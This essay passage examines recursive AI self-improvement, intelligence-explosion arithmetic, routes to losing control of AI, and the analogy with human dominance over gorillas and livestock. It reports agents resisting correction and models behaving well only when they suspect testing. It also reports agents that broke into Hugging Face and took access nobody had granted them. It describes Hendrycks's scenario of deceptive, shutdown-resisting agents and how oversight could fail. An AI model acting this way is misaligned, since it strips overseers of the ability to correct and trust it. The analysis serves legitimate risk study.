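Suppose that engineers let the grain forecaster rewrite its code every month, and its accuracy rises by two points each time. This is repeated improvement. It is recursive only if the later versions are also better at rewriting code. To find out, the engineers could give the first and fifth versions the same program to improve and the same computing budget. If M(*i*, *a*) is the expected gain when version *i* works on program *a*, recursive improvement requires

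M(new version, *a*) > M(old version, *a*).

The forecaster's accuracy can't show whether the improver is getting better. An improver that never gets better could still produce steady gains, and one that does might produce smaller gains because the easy ones are gone.

People also use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. AISI notes that it often means full automation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead uses it much as the formula does. In this sense, people and AI systems can improve recursively as a group, and greater use of AI in research doesn't by itself show that they are doing so. AIDE²'s eight-day run was automated but not recursive in this sense, because the same agent, built by the company's engineers, proposed all 99 rewrites, and the improved agents never took over that job.

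Srikanth and colleagues then ran the comparison the formula calls for, which they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps of the run and let it drive the outer loop in place of the engineers' agent. Both started from the same research agent, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The discovered agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but the runs varied too much to establish a difference. More runs would have been too expensive.

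The Darwin Gödel Machine offers better evidence. Its improved agents make the next changes, and Zhang and colleagues compared it with a version in which the original agent made every change. The full system did better, as we would expect if the later agents were better at making improvements. The result may depend on the subject being coding, since an agent that edits its own code is doing the same kind of work that the benchmark measures. Skill at growing crops or treating patients would not help an agent edit its code as directly.

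The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also can't change how the system selects parents or maintains the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit their own procedure for making changes. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure of how well all of an agent's descendants perform, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This measure is closer to M than a benchmark score is, because the agent that programs best may not produce the best successors.

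The Qwen model repeatedly improved itself by editing its weights, but every session started from the original weights, so the eighth session's edit didn't build on the second's. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a design in which each edit can build on earlier ones. A model writes a program that changes its weights, and the changed model is tested on a hidden set of problems. If the score rises, the changed model writes the next edit.

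The most important evidence for recursive improvement comes from whole companies, where people are still involved. METR spent eleven weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with unusual access to the company's data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on a combined index of benchmarks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

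If that is right, better models are helping Anthropic produce better models faster, which is recursive improvement in the sense of the formula. But the estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index also mostly covers tasks with clear answers, where AI systems are strongest. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other companies speed up too.

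## How could this end in a general AI that people cannot control?

If METR is right, AI is already helping one company improve its models faster, but faster research doesn't by itself take control away from anyone. For the grain forecaster to become a general AI that people can't control, it would have to gain much broader abilities, and people would have to lose the means to correct or stop it. In the older argument, both follow from the forecaster's goal, but in practice developers have supplied most of the broader abilities themselves.

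### From a narrow system to a general one

In the older argument, the forecaster starts with the weather but eventually needs to model markets and politicians as well. Each new subject gives it practice in inventing methods, and those methods require more computers, money and access. By then it can use its skills for other purposes. For example, if it can predict how a minister will react to a report, it can also choose the report that will get its budget raised.

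According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), proponents of this argument think the route ends with a superintelligence that needs control of abundant resources and won't let people replace it or change its goals.

The weakest part of this story is the claim that the system's learning would broaden. The forecaster gains nothing from studying a subject that can't change its forecast, and AlphaGo became a champion after learning only Go.

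Developers instead trained language models first on text about nearly every subject, and only then to pursue particular tasks. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes the second stage. Specialist companies divide the economy into ever narrower kinds of work, such as financing the purchase of a foreign company, and hire an expert in each to build a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and a definition of success. AI developers buy thousands of these simulated offices and let their models practise in them. A ministry that wanted a grain forecaster today could give the job to a model already trained on text about weather, markets, politics and software.

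| Step in the older argument | What has happened |
|---|---|
| The system learns about many subjects because its goal requires it | Developers supplied the knowledge in training |
| It comes to understand servers, permissions and shutdown | This came with the same training |
| It improves its own methods | Developers order the improvements, and AI does a growing share of the work |
| It acquires computing power and access | Developers and customers grant most of it, though some agents have taken more |
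| It resists correction | Some agents have done so in tests and incidents, on a small scale |

The argument therefore no longer depends on the claim that a narrow system will broaden itself. It still depends on a system becoming much more capable than people, having a goal that conflicts with theirs and being able to achieve that goal despite their opposition. Starting with a general system may even make such a conflict less likely, because a model trained on human writing has already learned what people object to. A system that started with only rainfall data would have had to learn this later.

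### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's predicted intelligence explosion is one way a system might come to surpass people. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage in which Good says he thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also called the machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as Scribner (2026) reports in *What "RSI" means*.

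"Unquestionably" was too strong, because Good's argument doesn't settle how long each improvement would take. Suppose that each doubling of a system's ability doubles the speed of research, but that the next doubling takes *k* times as much work. If the first takes 12 months, the *n*th takes

T(*n*) = 12 × (*k*/2)^(*n*−1) months.

| *k* | First four doublings (months) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
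| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.1 | The total never exceeds 48 months |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | The pace stays constant |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Each doubling takes longer than the last |

When *k* is below 2, the durations add up to at most 12/(1 − *k*/2) months, which is 48 if *k* is 1.5. After 43 months, ability has doubled eight times, to 256 times its starting level, and the next doubling takes about five weeks. The formula then predicts infinitely many doublings in the remaining five months. That is impossible in practice, so the result means only that progress accelerates until something the formula leaves out limits it. A high *k* does not make people safe either. If *k* is 3, ability still grows sixteenfold in about eight years.

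Economists usually use a related number, *r*, the returns to research effort, which is how many times ability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Since *k* = 2^(1/*r*), progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. GovAI cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, which means a *k* between about 1.8 and 1.4. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in this range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

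Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating ability as a single quantity. On that assumption, a large enough crowd of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it gets from each unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks. With a separate return for each, an explosion requires

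min(*r* for efficiency, *r* for capability) > 1.

Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, which is equivalent to a *k* of about 1.9. The uncertainty range for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52, equivalent to a *k* of 4.7 to 1.3. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew values from such ranges. The rate was zero among the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the 20% with the fastest. We can't tell from the available data which side of the threshold for an explosion we are on.

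The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, though he still expects very rapid progress. One of his reasons for scepticism was that nobody could yet see an acceleration. That reason looks weaker since METR published its estimate for Anthropic in November. But the estimate doesn't refute his main claim, because progress can speed up for a time even if the loop is too weak to keep it accelerating.

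### What could slow it down

Computing power may limit how much automation speeds up AI research, because a thousand brilliant researchers who share 25 servers can't run more tests than the servers allow. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. An intelligence explosion is possible if it replaces them well. Otherwise, automating research doesn't cause one, except in the unlikely case where a fixed human staff would have caused one anyway. GovAI finds the evidence mixed. Limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion can't happen if experiments must grow in step with the largest models, but researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments.

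Training time could limit this growth, since training a leading model can take three months or more. If every doubling required one such run, the doubling times in the series with a *k* of 1.5 would stop shrinking at the sixth doubling and stay at three months. Ability would still grow sixteenfold every year, though that isn't an explosion. Developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one, which weakens this limit.

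A program can check a proof or a piece of code within seconds, but a crop forecaster has to wait a year for the next harvest. Cotra and Narayanan discuss this delay in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* for systems such as self-driving cars, which have to encounter failures in real conditions to learn from them. People may also refuse to be test subjects while these systems learn.

Some tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives an example that applies to the forecaster. Small disturbances in the atmosphere grow so quickly that nobody will ever predict the weather precisely a year ahead. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that a surprising number of tasks have limits of this kind and that people are already close to them. He concludes that recursive self-improvement wouldn't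 automatically lead to superintelligence. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon excel at everything, but it is less reassuring about control, because a system could break into a computer network without being able to make such forecasts.

### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its AI timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the one who expected a superhuman AI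 researcher soonest had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029.

Their main reason is METR's report on Anthropic, from which they infer that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. This is about the figure we get by crediting AI with 80% of METR's estimated speedup. Simple extrapolations of recent trends then give dates between early July 2027 and mid-2028. Among the runs of the group's main model that match the 1.7 figure, the median date is February 2027.

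The report's weaknesses make these dates less reliable. If the group had started from METR's lower estimate, which includes other companies' models, the same calculation would give a speedup from AI of only about 1.3-fold. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. The forecasters' own model had also put the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November at less than 4%, so it was a poor guide to the development they now rely on.

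Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. They had been too optimistic about speed in 2025 and too cautious in the summer of 2026. Anthropic gives no date. It writes that an AI able to develop its own successor isn't inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are ready.

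### What else loss of control requires

A highly capable AI that shares people's goals, or that people can still switch off, hasn't escaped control. In the case that worries researchers most, a capable system actively works against its overseers, and three further conditions have to hold:

- The system has a goal that conflicts with what people want. For the forecaster, this could be accuracy at any price.
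- It can resist correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence, lists deception and the ability to maintain copies of itself among the relevant skills, and adds that the environment in which people deploy the system also matters.
- People fail to notice, or notice too late to act.

The chance of losing control of such a system is then

P(conflict) × P(it can resist, given conflict) × P(people notice too late, given both).

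If each of these three conditions had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. Better security that cut the second figure to 10% would reduce the combined chance to 2.5%, even if nobody had learned how to give AI the right goals. But the conditions aren't independent. A system whose goal conflicts with its overseers' has a reason to hide the conflict, which makes late discovery more likely.

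Speed makes noticing harder. Suppose the ministry needs six months to test each new version of the forecaster. In the series with a *k* of 1.5, every doubling after the third takes less than six months, so a successor replaces each version before its tests end. The ministry could require each test to finish before work on the next version begins. That would stop the acceleration, but a rival without such a rule would pull ahead.

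*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever the systems improve faster than the controls. A wider gap doesn't prove that the controls are inadequate, since they may have started with a large margin.

### Sudden and gradual routes

People could lose control of AI suddenly through an intelligence explosion. GovAI estimates that, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of them. Such companies now employ a few thousand people. People would then do little of the research themselves and could lose the skill to find faults in it. A system whose goal conflicts with people's goals might build that goal into its successors or break out of its developer's computers. About 1,200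 agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and GovAI warns that more capable agents could form lasting networks that are hard to contain.

If such systems could copy themselves, competition between the copies could make resource-seeking more common, even if no system reasoned that resources were useful. Scribner reports that some experts expect the systems best at acquiring computing power and money to grow fastest. Suppose one version acquires computers fast enough to double its numbers every month, while another takes two months to double. Starting from one copy each, after a year there would be 4,096 copies of the faster version and 64 of the slower, so the faster version would make up more than 98% of the population.

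GovAI makes this case in a September 2026 paper that is also the latest joint warning from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern neural-network research. They and their co-authors, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, write that loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. They urge governments to prepare now because an explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking. They present this as a serious possibility but stress how uncertain it is. For example, AI might surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it does so generally, and it could also speed up safety research.

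The gradual route does not require an intelligence explosion. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to systems far less capable than a superintelligence. For example, the ministry might rely on the forecaster for ten years. First it stops checking how the forecasts are made, but still decides how to use them. Then the officials who ran the ground surveys retire, and grain traders, insurers and importers tie their contracts to the forecasts. The minister can still order a shutdown, but nobody could run the grain market the next morning without the forecasts.

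The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control. The forecaster can do damage without having a conflicting goal or resisting anyone, by making a serious error that people can no longer detect or readily correct. This route gives people more time than an intelligence explosion would, and the ministry could reverse it by training new surveyors. But each step saves money and looks reasonable, so there may never be an obvious time to object.

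### Does capability bring power?

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, reject the sudden route's assumption that a more capable system is also more powerful. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains that people who fear superintelligence treat this as true almost by definition, and so concentrate on keeping control of such a system. Kapoor and Narayanan think power depends on access, which people can withhold. Kapoor said in a podcast described by the Carnegie Endowment that even a capable system needs human and institutional choices before it can wield power in the world. The forecaster may work out that closing a certain port would raise its accuracy, but it can't close the port unless someone has connected it to the harbour's controls.

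This view has some historical support. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power, and Narayanan expects organisations to hand work over to AI at a similar pace. AI's unreliability also slows this handover. His team found that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Narayanan regards a future in which AI owns and runs companies as a disaster whether or not the AI has good goals. He thinks preventing it will take difficult political work, and he doesn't assume that people will withhold access on their own.

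The July incident poses a problem for this argument, because the agents took access that nobody had granted them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. But they maintain that known security methods would have prevented the break-in, and they are cautiously optimistic that controls can keep up if companies invest in them. They also point out that the public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did.

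That last advantage may disappear as technology improves. If a break-in takes 20 steps and an agent succeeds at each 95% of the time, only 36% of attempts work, and the failures give defenders plenty of warning. If the agent succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time, 98% of attempts work, and defenders have few failures to learn from.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long worked on the control problem, doubts that people will keep control of access either. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026) reports that in November he asked who will remain in control as AI agents gain autonomy. Companies have a commercial reason to give AI more autonomy, as they already do when they let it do their own research. An access limit protects people only if the organisations that could profit from removing it keep it in place.

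The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that human involvement in research is a valuable bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to step in, and that this protection could fail if self-improvement were fully automated. He thinks regulating fully automated self-improvement would be better than limiting computing power. He also welcomed OpenAI's statement that developers shouldn't attempt it until they can do so safely. Lifland and colleagues go further and call for a pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, now.

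Narayanan and Lifland's team disagree most sharply about whether people will soon become dispensable in research. Narayanan expects that even if AI can carry out every task people can specify, people will still do essential work between the tasks. If he is right, an AI company that dismissed its human researchers in 2027 would soon get stuck. If Lifland and colleagues are right, that company would overtake one staffed by the world's best researchers working without AI.

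## Is human dominance over other species a good guide?

People have never dealt with anything more capable than themselves, so there is no earlier case to check these forecasts against. Other animals, however, have had to deal with people. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet people now largely decide where gorillas live and whether they survive. Since 1863, writers have used such comparisons to suggest what could happen to people if machines surpassed them.

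### From Butler to the "second species"

The oldest version of this comparison is *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler argued that machines were advancing so much faster than animals and plants that they would succeed people, who would then be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He was partly joking, and described the knob under a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ, but he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

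In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC radio, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) compared the danger from intelligent machines with the theoretical possibility that people might be "superseded by the pig or the rat". He said nobody worries about pigs and rats because they have lived beside us for so long without growing much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and would almost certainly come within a thousand years, if it came at all. Even if people kept control by turning off the power at the right moments, he said, they would feel humbled as a species.

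Stuart Russell gave the comparison its best-known name, the "gorilla problem", in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to people, and the future of gorillas now depends on what people allow. Russell asks, in a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review, "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes the premise behind this question, that people's control over other species "is a result of our intelligence".

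The AI researcher Richard Ngo turned the comparison into an explicit argument. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls it the "second species" argument and sets it out in four steps:

1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than people.
2. These systems will be agents with large, long-term goals.
3. By default, those goals will conflict with what people want.
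4. Such systems would gain control of humanity's future through better intelligence, technology and coordination.

People would then be only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and could no longer decide their own future. Ngo is most confident about step 1, then 4, then 3, then 2, in each case assuming that the earlier steps hold. What happened to gorillas bears mainly on step 4 and isn't evidence for steps 2 and 3, the two about goals, which he is least sure of.

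*Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a page on the wiki of the research group AI Impacts, gives a shorter version of the argument. People dominate other animals because of their superior cognitive abilities, so if AI surpasses those abilities, people will lose control and the future will lose most of its value. This version omits the steps about goals, and without them the conclusion doesn't follow, because a more capable AI with the same goals as people might leave people in charge.

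No version of the argument requires AI to hate people. A farmer who clears a forest to plant maize usually has nothing against the gorillas living in it. The farmer wants the land, and the gorillas can't stop the clearing or offer anything in exchange for the trees.

### What happened to other mammals

Greenspoon and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, estimated the combined weight of the world's mammals.

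| Group | Weight (million tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 | 58% |
| People | 390 | 36% |
| Wild sea mammals | 40 | 4% |
| Wild land mammals | 20 | 2% |

There are about 3 kilograms of wild land mammal for each person alive. The total mass of these animals is uncertain, between 13 and 38 million tonnes, but even 38 million tonnes is only a tenth of the weight of all people. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that the mass of wild mammals has fallen about sixfold since before the extinctions of large animals that began some 50,000 years ago. Over the same period, people and their livestock made the total mass of mammals grow about fourfold.

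*Guns, germs, and trees* (Strindberg et al., 2018) combined surveys of 59 sites in western equatorial Africa, where about 99% of all gorillas live. It estimated a population of about 362,000, falling by 2.7% a year, a rate that halves the population every 25 years. Hunting, the Ebola virus and the loss of forest caused most of the decline.

Mountain gorillas, a much smaller group farther east, have by contrast grown in number. Information Matters reports that they almost died out in the 1980s and that conservation work has brought their number up to around 1,000. Rangers guard them and vets treat their injuries. The gap in intelligence between people and gorillas is the same in both places, so it can't explain why one population is shrinking and the other growing. The populations fared differently because of what people wanted and how much effort they made. This fits Russell's claim that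 the future of gorillas depends on people. It also means we can't predict how a weaker species will fare just from how much more capable the other species is.

### What made people dominant?

Russell's premise is that intelligence gave people control. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but haven't dominated them in any obvious sense. One could reply that elephants and moths hardly compete for anything, or that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold that elephants don't reach. But if people are the only species above the threshold, we have only one case, and we can't tell from it which of people's many unusual traits mattered.

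People also don't surpass other animals in every mental ability. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. He uses this against the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Chimpanzees are ahead in one of these dimensions, yet they survive only because people let them. AI Impacts gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no power over people. So the question is which mental abilities bring control, since some don't.

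One clue is that people with brains about as large as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, and for most of that time they were one large mammal among many. When farming began about 12,000 years ago, there were only a few million people. They accumulated tools and knowledge in the meantime without their brains getting larger.

Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. In tests of space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. In tests of social learning, communication and reading other people's intentions, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. The difference was clearest in social learning. When an experimenter showed them how to get a reward out of a tube,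 most of the children copied the method and very few of the apes did.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the apes had to learn from a member of another species. Testing two-year-olds also can't show how far an adult's reasoning exceeds a chimpanzee's. Still, the result is what we would expect if two-year-olds' main advantage over apes were a talent for learning from others.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich builds a larger theory on this talent in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that no individual is clever enough to invent what even a small society knows. People copy methods, make small changes and pass them on, so useful methods accumulate over generations. He gives the example of a group of Inuit in northwestern Greenland who could no longer build kayaks after an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older members. The survivors were no less intelligent than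 their parents, and food was scarce enough to give them strong reason to reinvent the boats. Yet they went without kayaks for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and taught them how to build them.

Henrich illustrates the theory with two imaginary populations. Each Genius has a 10% chance of inventing something in a lifetime, but has only one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has a 0.1% chance but has ten friends. A person who has a friend with the invention picks it up from that friend half the time. If *p* is the chance of inventing it alone and *k* is the number of friends, the share *x* of the population that ends up with the invention satisfies

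*x* = 1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*/2)^*k*.

For the Geniuses *x* is 18%, and for the Butterflies it is 99.9%. The Butterflies' nine additional friends more than make up for the Geniuses' hundredfold advantage in inventiveness. The calculation assumes that friends are always willing to teach and that the invention is easy enough to copy, so it shows how culture could outweigh individual intelligence but doesn't prove that it did.

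*Limits to Learning*, a forum post about AI, describes cultural evolution as ordinary learning plus copying between individuals, so that not everything a person learned is lost when they die. The post also points out that culture changed human bodies, for instance by making people weaker once tools did more of the heavy work.

Russell could accept most of this, since the ability to absorb a culture is itself a mental ability. A chimpanzee raised among engineers does not become one. His premise holds if "intelligence" includes social learning, but the explanation for human dominance still affects what we should expect from AI.

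### A clever individual or a well-informed crowd

If individual intelligence made people dominant, AI becomes dangerous once a single system can outthink its operators, and it might matter little whether that system has copies or contact with other systems. If culture made people dominant, a single brilliant system would be like a brilliant explorer stranded in the Arctic, who may starve where less gifted locals eat well because they learned from others how to find food.

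Developers train today's AI systems on a large part of what people have written, so a new system begins with much of the culture that took people thousands of years to build. Its copies can also share what they learn far more easily than people can. Suppose the grain ministry runs 1,000 copies of its forecaster, and each has the Butterflies' 0.1% chance of discovering a better method. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 10,000 copies, it is above 99.9%. The engineers can then install the method in every copy, so its spread doesn't depend on friendships or on lessons that work only half the time.

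This calculation treats the copies as independent, which they aren't. If training leads one copy to overlook a method, the others will probably overlook it too. Copies can also spread mistakes and bad aims. The OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026 divided up their work, but they also picked up goals from one another.

The cultural explanation is more reassuring in other respects. Gorillas could never read what people wrote about hunting them, but people can study what AI systems discover, with help from other AI systems. People would lose this advantage if the discoveries became too numerous or too hard to follow. Much of human culture also exists outside text, in manual skills, trust, and institutions such as courts and power companies. AI systems still depend on people for nearly all of these.

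Even if culture explains human dominance, the comparison is still a reason for concern about AI. The concern shifts from how clever the best system is to how many systems there are, how freely they share what they learn, and whether people can keep learning from them.

### People design AI, but gorillas did not design people

The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to people "by pure chance", as a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) puts it, while people are building AI deliberately. Developers choose what a system learns from, test it and can discard a version they dislike. Gorillas had no such choices and no warning, whereas people have discussed the danger of AI since Butler's day.

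People design AI systems, whereas no other species designed humans. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, but how much safety it provides depends on how well the designers understand what they are making. Turing argued in 1951 that even if a machine does only what people order it to do, people can give an order without knowing its consequences, just as they can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. Training a neural network fits this description well, because developers choose the data and the scoring rule, then have to run tests to find out what kind of system they have made.

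Deliberate selection can still work without full understanding. People bred wolves into dogs long before anyone knew about genes. They kept the animals that behaved well and got rid of those that bit, and they could judge a dog's temper by living with it. The method would be less reliable with an animal that knew which behaviour the breeder wanted and could imitate it. Some AI models may already imitate the desired behaviour when they suspect they are being tested.

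### Does dominance require a wish to dominate?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador raised another objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay for Scientific American. They argued that animals evolved a drive to survive, which in social species such as ours produced an urge to dominate others, and that AI has neither because it didn't evolve. The psychologist Steven Pinker has likewise accused writers about AI disasters of projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

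Russell replies that an AI needs no urge to dominate, because instrumental convergence would lead it to seek survival and resources anyway. Human treatment of other species gives this reply some independent support, since people did most of the damage to wild mammals while looking for meat, timber and farmland, and few of them wanted to dominate the animals. Removing an AI's urge to dominate would therefore remove one motive for harm but leave the more common one, the pursuit of resources.

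LeCun and Zador have a stronger case if their point is about how ambitious an AI's goals would be. Ngo writes that people owe their success not only to intelligence but also to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". People evolved appetites for food, children and status that have no natural stopping point, which gave them a reason to keep clearing forests. A grain forecaster that already scores 98 out of 100 has no comparable appetite. The comparison with people therefore fits a system with an open-ended goal much better than one with a modest goal. Ngo suspects that his arguments about AI goals may rely too heavily on the human example, though he sees no clear way to reason about general intelligence without it.

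### Natural selection among AI systems

Even if AI begins without evolved drives, it might acquire them by evolving. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection needs only a population whose members differ, pass on their traits and vary in how successfully they spread, not genes or bodies. AI systems meet these conditions, because developers build many kinds, copy the ones that work and abandon the rest.

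Hendrycks tells a fictional story to show where this could lead. One company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first agent's options and a few more, so it earns slightly more on average, and rivals copy it. As the agents improve, managers stop checking their work and let them control bank accounts and hiring, since a company that insisted on checking everything would fall behind. Agents that persuade people to leave them switched on stay in use longer. After many rounds, most of the influential agents are deceptive and seek power, though nobody set out to build them that way.

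Butler had noticed that people's own choices of useful machines played the part that natural selection plays among animals. Whether Hendrycks's prediction comes true depends on which of these two kinds of selection is stronger. Suppose selfish agents spread 100*s*% faster than others in each generation, and people detect and remove a fraction *c* of them. The ratio of selfish agents to others is then multiplied in each generation by

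(1 + *s*) × (1 − *c*).

If *s* is 5% and one agent in 1,000 is selfish at the start, selfish agents will be in the majority after about 142 generations if nobody removes any. If people remove 5% of them each generation, the product is 0.9975 and the selfish agents slowly disappear. If the selfish agents hide well and people remove only 1%, they still become the majority after about 178 generations.

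Generation length matters a great deal. If a company releases a new model every four months, 142 generations take 47 years. If agents made altered copies of themselves every hour, 142 generations would take six days. Hendrycks likewise compares human generations, which last decades, with AI generations that could last minutes.

One weakness of the argument is its definition of selfishness. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which builds on Hendrycks's paper, counts any trait as selfish if it expands the influence of AI at people's expense, whatever the AI intends. By this standard, an AI that helps its developers build a more intelligent but less understandable successor has behaved selfishly, even if it was following orders. Selection for selfishness in this broad sense is quite plausible and could erode human control, but it doesn't show that AI systems would come to want power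 in the way that LeCun and Zador deny.

Customers also reward obedience. A company will replace an agent that spends the company's money on something it didn't want, and dog breeders have shown that selection can make a population tamer. Hendrycks answers that even if some developers build altruistic AI, others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete it. He doubts that the mechanisms that led people to cooperate with each other, such as kinship and returning favours, would make AI cooperate with people. His remedies include designing AI agents' goals more carefully, limiting what the agents may do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. In the formula, the aim would be to lower *s* and raise *c*.

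### Cattle, horses and rats

Livestock, like gorillas, live in a world run by people. They outweigh all wild mammals about tenfold, and judged by numbers alone, cows and chickens are very successful. But they have lost almost all control over where they live, when they breed and when they die. Being useful to a more capable species protected their numbers, but not their freedom or, in many cases, their welfare. Few people who have seen a modern poultry shed would agree with Butler's claim that people treat their animals "with great kindness".

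Animals can also stop being useful to people. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work. This decline involved no hostility toward the animals; their owners simply stopped breeding them. Butler saw that his own reassurance had a similar limit, because the machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce without them. At present AI needs a great many people to make chips, run power stations and mine copper, which gives people some bargaining power while that dependence lasts.

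Rats show that a less capable species can survive alongside a more capable one without being useful to it. People have poisoned and trapped rats for centuries and still share nearly every large city with them, because rats breed quickly, eat what people throw away and stay out of sight. But people can eradicate them with enough effort. In 2018, conservationists declared the island of South Georgia free of rats after spreading poison across it from helicopters. People would also find it hard to survive this way alongside a more capable AI, because people breed slowly and need a great deal of land, food and energy.

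Sam Altman drew a different lesson in 2017, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes. He expected two species that both want to be dominant to come into conflict, so he thought people's best hope was probably to merge with the machines, although no pair of animal species offers a precedent for that.

### What the comparison can bear

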